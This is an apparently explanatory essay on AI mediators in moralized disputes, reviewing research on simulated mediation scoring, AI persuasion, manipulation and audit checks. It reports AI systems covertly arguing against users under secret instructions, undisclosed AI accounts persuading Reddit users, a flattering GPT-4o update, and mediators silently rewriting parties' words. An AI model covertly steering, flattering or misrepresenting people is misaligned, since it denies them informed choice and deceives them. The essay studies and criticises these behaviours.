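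The averages were highest for disputes between buyers and sellers (41.3%) and lower for public policy (22.4%), the field closest to the shelter dispute. Every mediator did worse when both parties were quick to anger. The two models that stepped in fastest after a setback had the lowest overall scores, so an AI that interrupts more isn't necessarily mediating better.

One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the parties, graded the conversations and was also one of the eight mediators. It came third as a mediator, so its grades didn't obviously favour its own mediation. They also closely matched those of two human experts (a correlation of 0.82 across 1,844 excerpts), which is good evidence that the model can assess how far the parties in a transcript have agreed. But that match doesn't show that real people would have agreed in the same conversation, or that they would keep the agreement.

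The score also does not measure whether an agreement is fair, as Yun and colleagues acknowledge. In the case of the threat to burn down the shelter, a mediator who traded a spring opening for an end to the threats could score 100%, while one who excluded the threat from the bargaining might score zero.

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran over 14,000 simulated mediations of 330 Chinese civil disputes and measured success in several ways. Each simulated party reported whether it accepted the final solution and, separately, how satisfied it was. A model acting as an outside judge rated how far the parties had converged and how likely they were to end up in court. Separate measures help reveal agreements that a party accepts without being satisfied, and Chen and colleagues report a pattern of "surface-level consensus."

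They also sorted disputes by cause, with categories including missing information, scarce resources and misconduct, and a dispute could have several causes. An AI mediator with such a list could record both the nurse's need for predictable hours and her accusation of discrimination. But the mediator would still struggle with the shelter dispute, because a clash of values is not one of the five main categories.

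Simulated parties may also be too polite. Legal experts compared simulated mediations with human ones for 20 disputes and judged them equal in most respects. They preferred the simulated parties six times and the human ones once for avoiding offence, and otherwise saw no difference. A mediator that performs well with such parties has had little exposure to openly angry people.

### When models do the scoring

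*From Moderation to Mediation* also used models to judge models. Li and colleagues collected 737 hostile Reddit threads on subjects from parenting to religion. For each thread, three large models proposed principles for good mediation, and human annotators edited the combined list. A judge model then used these principles to score how well twelve models assessed the quarrel and tried to calm it.

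All twelve models averaged between 7.81 and 8.41 out of 10. The lowest score went to a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop, and the highest to two versions of Claude 4.5. The scores may be this close because calming a Reddit thread is easy, or because the judge, itself a small Llama model, couldn't tell a good intervention from a passable one.

Li and colleagues also had a model write the users' replies after an intervention. The replies contained fewer hostile words and exclamation marks, but were almost as argumentative as before. This would be a reasonable outcome if real users reacted the same way, since people can calm down without giving up their side. However, counting hostile words is a crude test of calm, because it can miss accusations such as "You are willing to let children die."

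*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason to distrust model judges. The study added two options to each of 307 two-option moral dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side. The other was a "reframed" alternative that introduced a new moral principle, an overlooked person or group, or a different timescale or institution. In the shelter dispute, a compromise might be to open the building only after school hours, and a reframed alternative might be to ask three neighbouring towns to share the duty of housing people. Unlike interest reframing, a reframed alternative can still address the moral question.

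People wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often people and 15 models chose one of the added options over the original two.

| Who chose | Options written by people | Options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 language models (average) | 41.0% | 82.0% |

People liked the two sets of options about equally, but the models chose GPT-5's twice as often. Models from other companies showed the same preference, so GPT-5 favouring its own writing doesn't fully explain the result. The two sets belonged to different dilemmas, and the researchers had filtered GPT-5's options, so the comparison doesn't prove that authorship caused the difference. It is still a good reason not to let one model judge whether people will like another model's proposal.

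People chose compromises more often than reframed alternatives (34.8% against 25.6% for options written by people). This suggests that an AI mediator should offer an ordinary compromise alongside any reframed alternative. When people's safety was at stake in a dilemma, both people and models rarely chose either option. The parents and the backers each believe that somebody's safety is at stake, so they may also reject both.

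Automated scoring is most useful for comparing two versions of the same mediator before anyone relies on it. A designer could run a thousand simulated shelter disputes overnight and discover that one version keeps deleting accusations. But only the parties can say whether a restatement captures what they meant, and they would need to be asked again some weeks after signing an agreement.

### Certainty when sacred values collide

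A model that reads a dispute correctly may still lean towards one side. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested this with clashes between sacred values in *Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard working paper. In April 2025 they ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 fifteen times each on choices taken from research with people. In one, the head of a company can afford to make its factories safer or to reduce their pollution, but not both.

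The models rated such clashes as much harder than a choice between a sacred value and profit (an average difficulty of 4.69 against 2.30). But in 52 of the 60 trials, they chose factory safety over less pollution or, in the other version, flood prevention over job training. People facing these clashes in earlier studies had split roughly evenly. Hubbard and colleagues compare the models' professed difficulty to crocodile tears, because a user may trust an adviser that seems to struggle with a decision it makes the same way almost every time.

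The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Fifteen runs of one model are more like asking one person fifteen times than asking fifteen people. The order of the options may also have mattered. When the models were asked to choose between two ordinary goods, they often declined, but when they did choose, they picked the first option 26 times and the second three times. The models are also out of date. Finally, consistently putting an immediate danger to life first is not irrational.

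A consistent preference is more troubling in a mediator than in an adviser, because the parties haven't asked a mediator to decide anything. An AI mediator that gives more weight to immediate physical danger might describe the risk of freezing in January vividly and the parents' right to a say in one flat sentence, then call its summary balanced. A designer could test for this by giving the model the same dispute many times, reversing the order of the two sides, and asking parents and backers which side each summary seems to favour.

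## Persuasion, manipulation and the duties of a mediator

An AI mediator whose summaries lean towards one side does more harm if it is good at persuading people. In written conversation, AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do.

### How far an AI can move people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. It moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. In another experiment, people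 could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. The claims didn't have to be true, because participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

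Moral language matters less here than the information a mediator supplies. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested eight persuasive strategies, including moral reframing, and Hackenburg and colleagues used the one that earlier work had identified as best, supplying information. So a designer who checks only a mediator's moral vocabulary could miss most of its influence. If the mediator gives the parents six findings about shelters and crime but gives the backers only one, it has favoured a side, even if its tone is polite and balanced. Short replies would limit this influence. In the second experiment, holding the AI to human length and speed cut its effect by about 4 points.

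When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring in a mediation, because an agreement signed on the day of the conversation would still bind people after their opinions had drifted back.

Some models are also more persuasive than others. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. If the parents and the backers each bring their own AI assistant to a dispute, the side with the more persuasive assistant may have an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case.

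### Hidden argument and open argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a less visible kind of influence. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some voters' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other voters used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

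Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, while one open conversation changed it by 21 points.

These results do not show that a mediator can safely hide its reframing, because the two treatments differed in much more than openness. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned. When it mentioned basic income, it typically used 54 words, against 212 in the open conversation. Parties to a mediation would not have the protection of such limited exposure, because they came to talk about the dispute.

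A smaller test in the same project is closer to mediation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations (the same scale as Cohen's d), five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument. The typical person in that group would score higher than about 57% of those given the balanced version. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.10.

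Participants partly noticed the covert argument. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but they trusted it as much as other participants trusted their chatbots. A party to a mediation may likewise sense that something is wrong without being able to say what.

Neither team tested interest reframing. They measured whether people moved towards one side's opinion, whereas a mediator's frame can change which concessions seem reasonable without changing either party's opinion. Still, the social media result suggests that an undisclosed slant can have a modest effect once people have to discuss the subject. The 21-point result suggests that influence can be large even when everyone can see it, so disclosing a frame to the parties doesn't remove the need for other limits on it.

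### What makes an influence manipulative

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts for four months on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 of the awards that users give to commenters who change their view. The users had asked for opposing arguments, so the arguments themselves can hardly have wronged them, but they hadn't agreed to be experimented on by software.

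Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's account of manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019) fits this case. They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. On their view, the target doesn't know about the influence and couldn't easily find out.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Evidence and sound arguments are legitimate, as are appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Techniques that exploit a psychological bias are illegitimate, and disclosing them wouldn't obviously change that.

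The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that the fault in manipulation is carelessness. A manipulator wants the influence to work but doesn't choose the method for how well it shows the other person good reasons. This account suits AI mediators because it doesn't depend on whether software has intentions. A company that trains a mediator to maximize signed agreements and never asks whether the parties understood them is careless in Klenk's sense, even if it publishes everything.

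Suppose a parent has told the mediator, "They are gambling with our children." The table shows four things the mediator might do.

| Act | Example |
|---|---|
| Offer a frame openly | "I could list what each of you needs. That would leave aside whether anyone is doing wrong. Shall I?" |
| Choose a frame silently | The mediator asks everyone for a list of needs and mentions no other way to proceed. |
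| Rewrite a party's words | The backers receive "I worry about the school gate" under the parent's name. |
| Attribute an unexpressed interest | "What the parents really want is to protect their house prices." |

The open offer is hard to fault on any of these accounts, provided the parent can refuse it without being treated as difficult. It could still be careless if the mediator offers the frame only because it leads to signed agreements.

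It is harder to judge a mediator who chooses the frame without telling the parties. Human mediators do this constantly, but a parent in the room can notice that all the questions are about needs and object. She can't do that if an AI sorts two hundred written submissions into "needs" before anyone meets. Concealment also looks worse when the mediator keeps quiet because the parties would reject the frame, since the mediator is then relying on their ignorance.

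Rewriting the parent's complaint is no worse than ordinary editing if she approves the new wording. If the software changes her words without asking, she loses control of her own complaint, and the backers are deceived about what she thinks, even if the meeting goes better afterwards.

Attributing an interest is usually the worst of the four. The backers will bargain over house prices, and the parent will have to defend herself against a motive she never expressed. If an AI has read her private messages and correctly infers that she worries about her mortgage, telling the backers would expose that worry. The mediator could avoid both problems by asking her privately, "Is any of this about the value of your house?"

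### If no wording is neutral

Defenders of silent reframing can reply that every summary frames the dispute in some way. A mediator can't repeat three hours of talk, so it has to leave things out, and the words it keeps will suit some people better than others. The women in the Boston abortion talks struggled to find even a noun they could all tolerate. If a mediator has to leave things out, it may seem arbitrary to object when it leaves out the accusation.

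A mediator has to choose a frame, and every frame leaves something out, but some omissions are much worse than others. In a moralized dispute, the accusation is often the main thing a party came to say, so a frame that omits it is often a bad one. A mediator could instead keep the moral claims in the frame: "The parents think it wrong to place this risk on children, and the backers think it wrong to leave people outside." This is shorter than most lists of interests, and both sides could recognize themselves in it.

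The reply also means that a mediator can't present interest reframing as the neutral option, because if no wording is neutral, "needs" and "interests" aren't neutral either.

Choosing an emphasis needn't be dishonest. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks whether they could have done anything for a pet that died of a preventable illness. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have helped, but it may point out that hindsight brings a clarity they lacked at the time. Similarly, a mediator can begin with the parents' fear for their children and discuss the accusation later. This doesn't deceive the parents as long as the mediator does get to the accusation.

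### What mediators owe the parties

American legal and mediation bodies published the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* in 1994 and revised them in 2005. In the 1994 description of mediation, a mediator "focuses the parties on their interests", so reframing a dispute in terms of interests was close to part of the job. The 2005 definition omits that phrase and refers to communication, negotiation and voluntary decisions.

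Both versions put self-determination first. *Mediators Standards of Conduct* (2026), a code for court mediations, defines it as a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes "free and informed choices". The mediator must tell the parties that they may withdraw, subject to the court's rules, and that nobody can force them to settle. A nurse who accepts a fixed rota without realizing that she can still complain of discrimination may have chosen freely, but she hasn't made an informed choice.

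The 2005 standards acknowledge that a mediator can't personally guarantee informed choices, but they forbid mediators to undermine self-determination to raise settlement rates. This is close to Klenk's complaint about careless influence. The standards also forbid mediators to knowingly misrepresent a material fact, which would cover an invented interest, though perhaps not a machine's unintentional misreading.

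Impartiality in these standards means freedom from favouritism, bias and prejudice. It doesn't require or justify treating a threat as equivalent to a complaint about parking. They also require a mediator who learns of domestic violence between the parties to take appropriate steps, which can include ending the mediation.

Codes of conduct are weakly enforced even for human mediators. Exon, in *Mediation Standards of Conduct*, allows that they may be a roadmap "without any teeth". Software adds another difficulty, because the person who chose the frame may never meet the parties. Rainey (2016) pointed out that the developer of an online platform affects a dispute through the assumptions built into the platform. A mediator who buys a system that classifies every complaint as a need has accepted the developer's frame, probably without discussing it.

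### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force for such practices since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI outright. The ban applies only if several conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
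- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Most interest reframing falls well short of this threshold. If an AI silently turns "inconsiderate" into "would like quiet after ten" and two neighbours agree on quiet hours, the wording may have changed one neighbour's decision, but nobody has suffered significant harm. The threshold is easier to reach in a violent marriage. Suppose an AI tells a wife that her husband "needs reassurance", leaves his threats out of the record, and she agrees to let him move back in. A court might find that this meets all the conditions, and the company couldn't defend itself by showing that it meant no harm, because an effect is enough. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

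The same article also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, again if they materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. An AI that timed a low offer for Thursday because it knew a tenant's rent was due on Friday would risk breaking this rule. It probably wouldn't break the rule by failing to notice her poverty, although Fiss would be just as worried about her.

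The Act also requires providers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Under this rule, the parents would learn that software is writing to them, but not that it is reframing their dispute. A town that wants reframing disclosed will have to ask for that in the contract.

### What AI companies ask of their models

Anthropic's rules are more specific about framing. Under its constitution, Claude should never create a false impression through "deceptive framing, selective emphasis" or technically true statements. The nurse's flip chart is an example of the last. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. For example, if only one side had threatened arson, "Feelings are running high on both sides" would be such an answer.

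Claude seems to be allowed to reframe a moral dispute as a conflict of interests if it does so openly. It may answer within a framework whose assumptions are clear from context, as when someone asks what a tarot card means. Companies that build on Claude may also restrict it to certain tasks, presumably including work on practical terms, but they may not have it use deceptive tactics that could harm users. A service advertised as "help with the practical side of your dispute" would fit these rules better than one that promised to resolve the whole dispute but ignored its moral side.

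The honesty rules apply less clearly to rewriting. They cover what Claude sincerely asserts as itself, and when a parent asks Claude to soften her message, the message is still her statement. Rules about harm govern that kind of help. But if the backers are using the same system and Claude passes off its own sentence as the parent's, it gives them a false impression, which the honesty rules forbid.

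On politics, Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms over loaded ones where possible and to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. These aims can conflict in a moralized dispute. Replacing "cruel" with "restrictive" is more neutral, but the backers may not recognize their complaint in it. A mediator should put recognition first, keeping the moral word and attributing it to the person who used it. Anthropic also asks Claude to offer multiple perspectives where people lack empirical or moral consensus. That applies to whether the town owes everyone a bed, but not to whether a man may threaten to burn the building down.

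OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has five organizing values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as including being truthful about what the model does, and supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A model that followed both values would tell the parents that it had reworded their complaint. Care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, so a mediator should also consider the shelter's future residents, even though it has never met them.

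An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, asked models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to default to objectivity. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. A mediator's decision about whether to keep the word "cruel" is one such case.

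In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promised never to use system messages, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. The promise is useful, but it doesn't bind a developer who builds a mediation service on OpenAI's models and writes "focus on impacts" into the instructions.

Published rules are also aims, not guarantees of behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that Claude gets a professional's discretion without a revocable licence or liability for bad decisions.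 The objection has force in mediation, even if Exon is right about the professionals' own codes. The parties need ways to check what a mediator does, whoever wrote its rules.

### Checks on an AI mediator

An AI mediator should disclose how it has framed the dispute. It could say, "I have listed what each of you needs. I have left out whether anyone acted wrongly, and you can raise that at any time." The parties can check this notice against the summary. A label such as "This summary was written by AI" is not enough, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

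Researchers could also test whether disclosure reduces agreement by giving the same interest-based summary to two groups of disputing pairs and telling only one group what the summary leaves out. If agreement were just as common among the informed pairs, the frame would seem to help for reasons the parties can accept. If agreement were much less common, much of the benefit would have depended on people not noticing the omission, and a mediator would have little justification for continuing to hide it.

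Consent should be private and specific. A parent who agrees to "make this calmer" has agreed to remove the insult, but perhaps not the claim that the backers are doing wrong, so the software should ask about that claim separately. She should be able to refuse without penalty and continue using the service with the moral language in place, because consent given out of fear proves little. The backers should know that the system may reword what they read, even if they have no right to see the parent's first draft.

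Each party should also be able to restore moral wording before a message goes out, for example with a button beside the new sentence. This right would cover the moral claim but not necessarily abusive phrasing, so a mediator may refuse to deliver "you are monsters" but must still deliver "I think what you are doing is wrong." If someone makes a threat, such as writing that the building will burn, the software should alert a human mediator instead of offering gentler wording.

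An auditor can count how often people restore their original wording, but a low figure could mean either that the restatements are good or that few people noticed the restore button. It would help to ask a sample of parties, after each session, to name their main complaint and then look for it in the summary.

Equal treatment is harder for a party to see, because she knows only how the system treated her. Anthropic tests Claude's political even-handedness with paired prompts from opposite sides, and an auditor could adapt the method. Suppose the auditor writes 200 moral accusations by parents and 200 by backers, matched for length, anger and seriousness. The system keeps the moral claim in 150 of the backers' messages (75%) and 110 of the parents' (55%). Chance would very rarely produce a 20-point gap in samples of that size, so the system probably gives more weight to the backers' moral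 claims.

The auditor should then keep the wording fixed and swap the roles. If a backer threatens a parent in one version and a parent threatens a backer in the other, both summaries should state who made the threat. A system that passes these tests may still be a bad mediator, because it could treat both sides equally by deleting every accusation. The auditor therefore has to measure how much of each side's accusations remains in the summaries, as well as the difference between the sides.

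The persuasion experiments suggest also counting the factual claims the system gives each side and checking how many are true. The two sides' totals don't have to match, since the parents may have asked more questions, but a large difference needs an explanation.

A system can pass all of this during an audit and behave differently after its owner changes the instructions. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors repeat the same prompts over time, because covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes. For a mediator, the auditor should also see the instructions and have the system summarize the same transcript twice, once to reach a settlement and once to record each side's complaint. Comparing the summaries would show what the system leaves out when it aims for a settlement.
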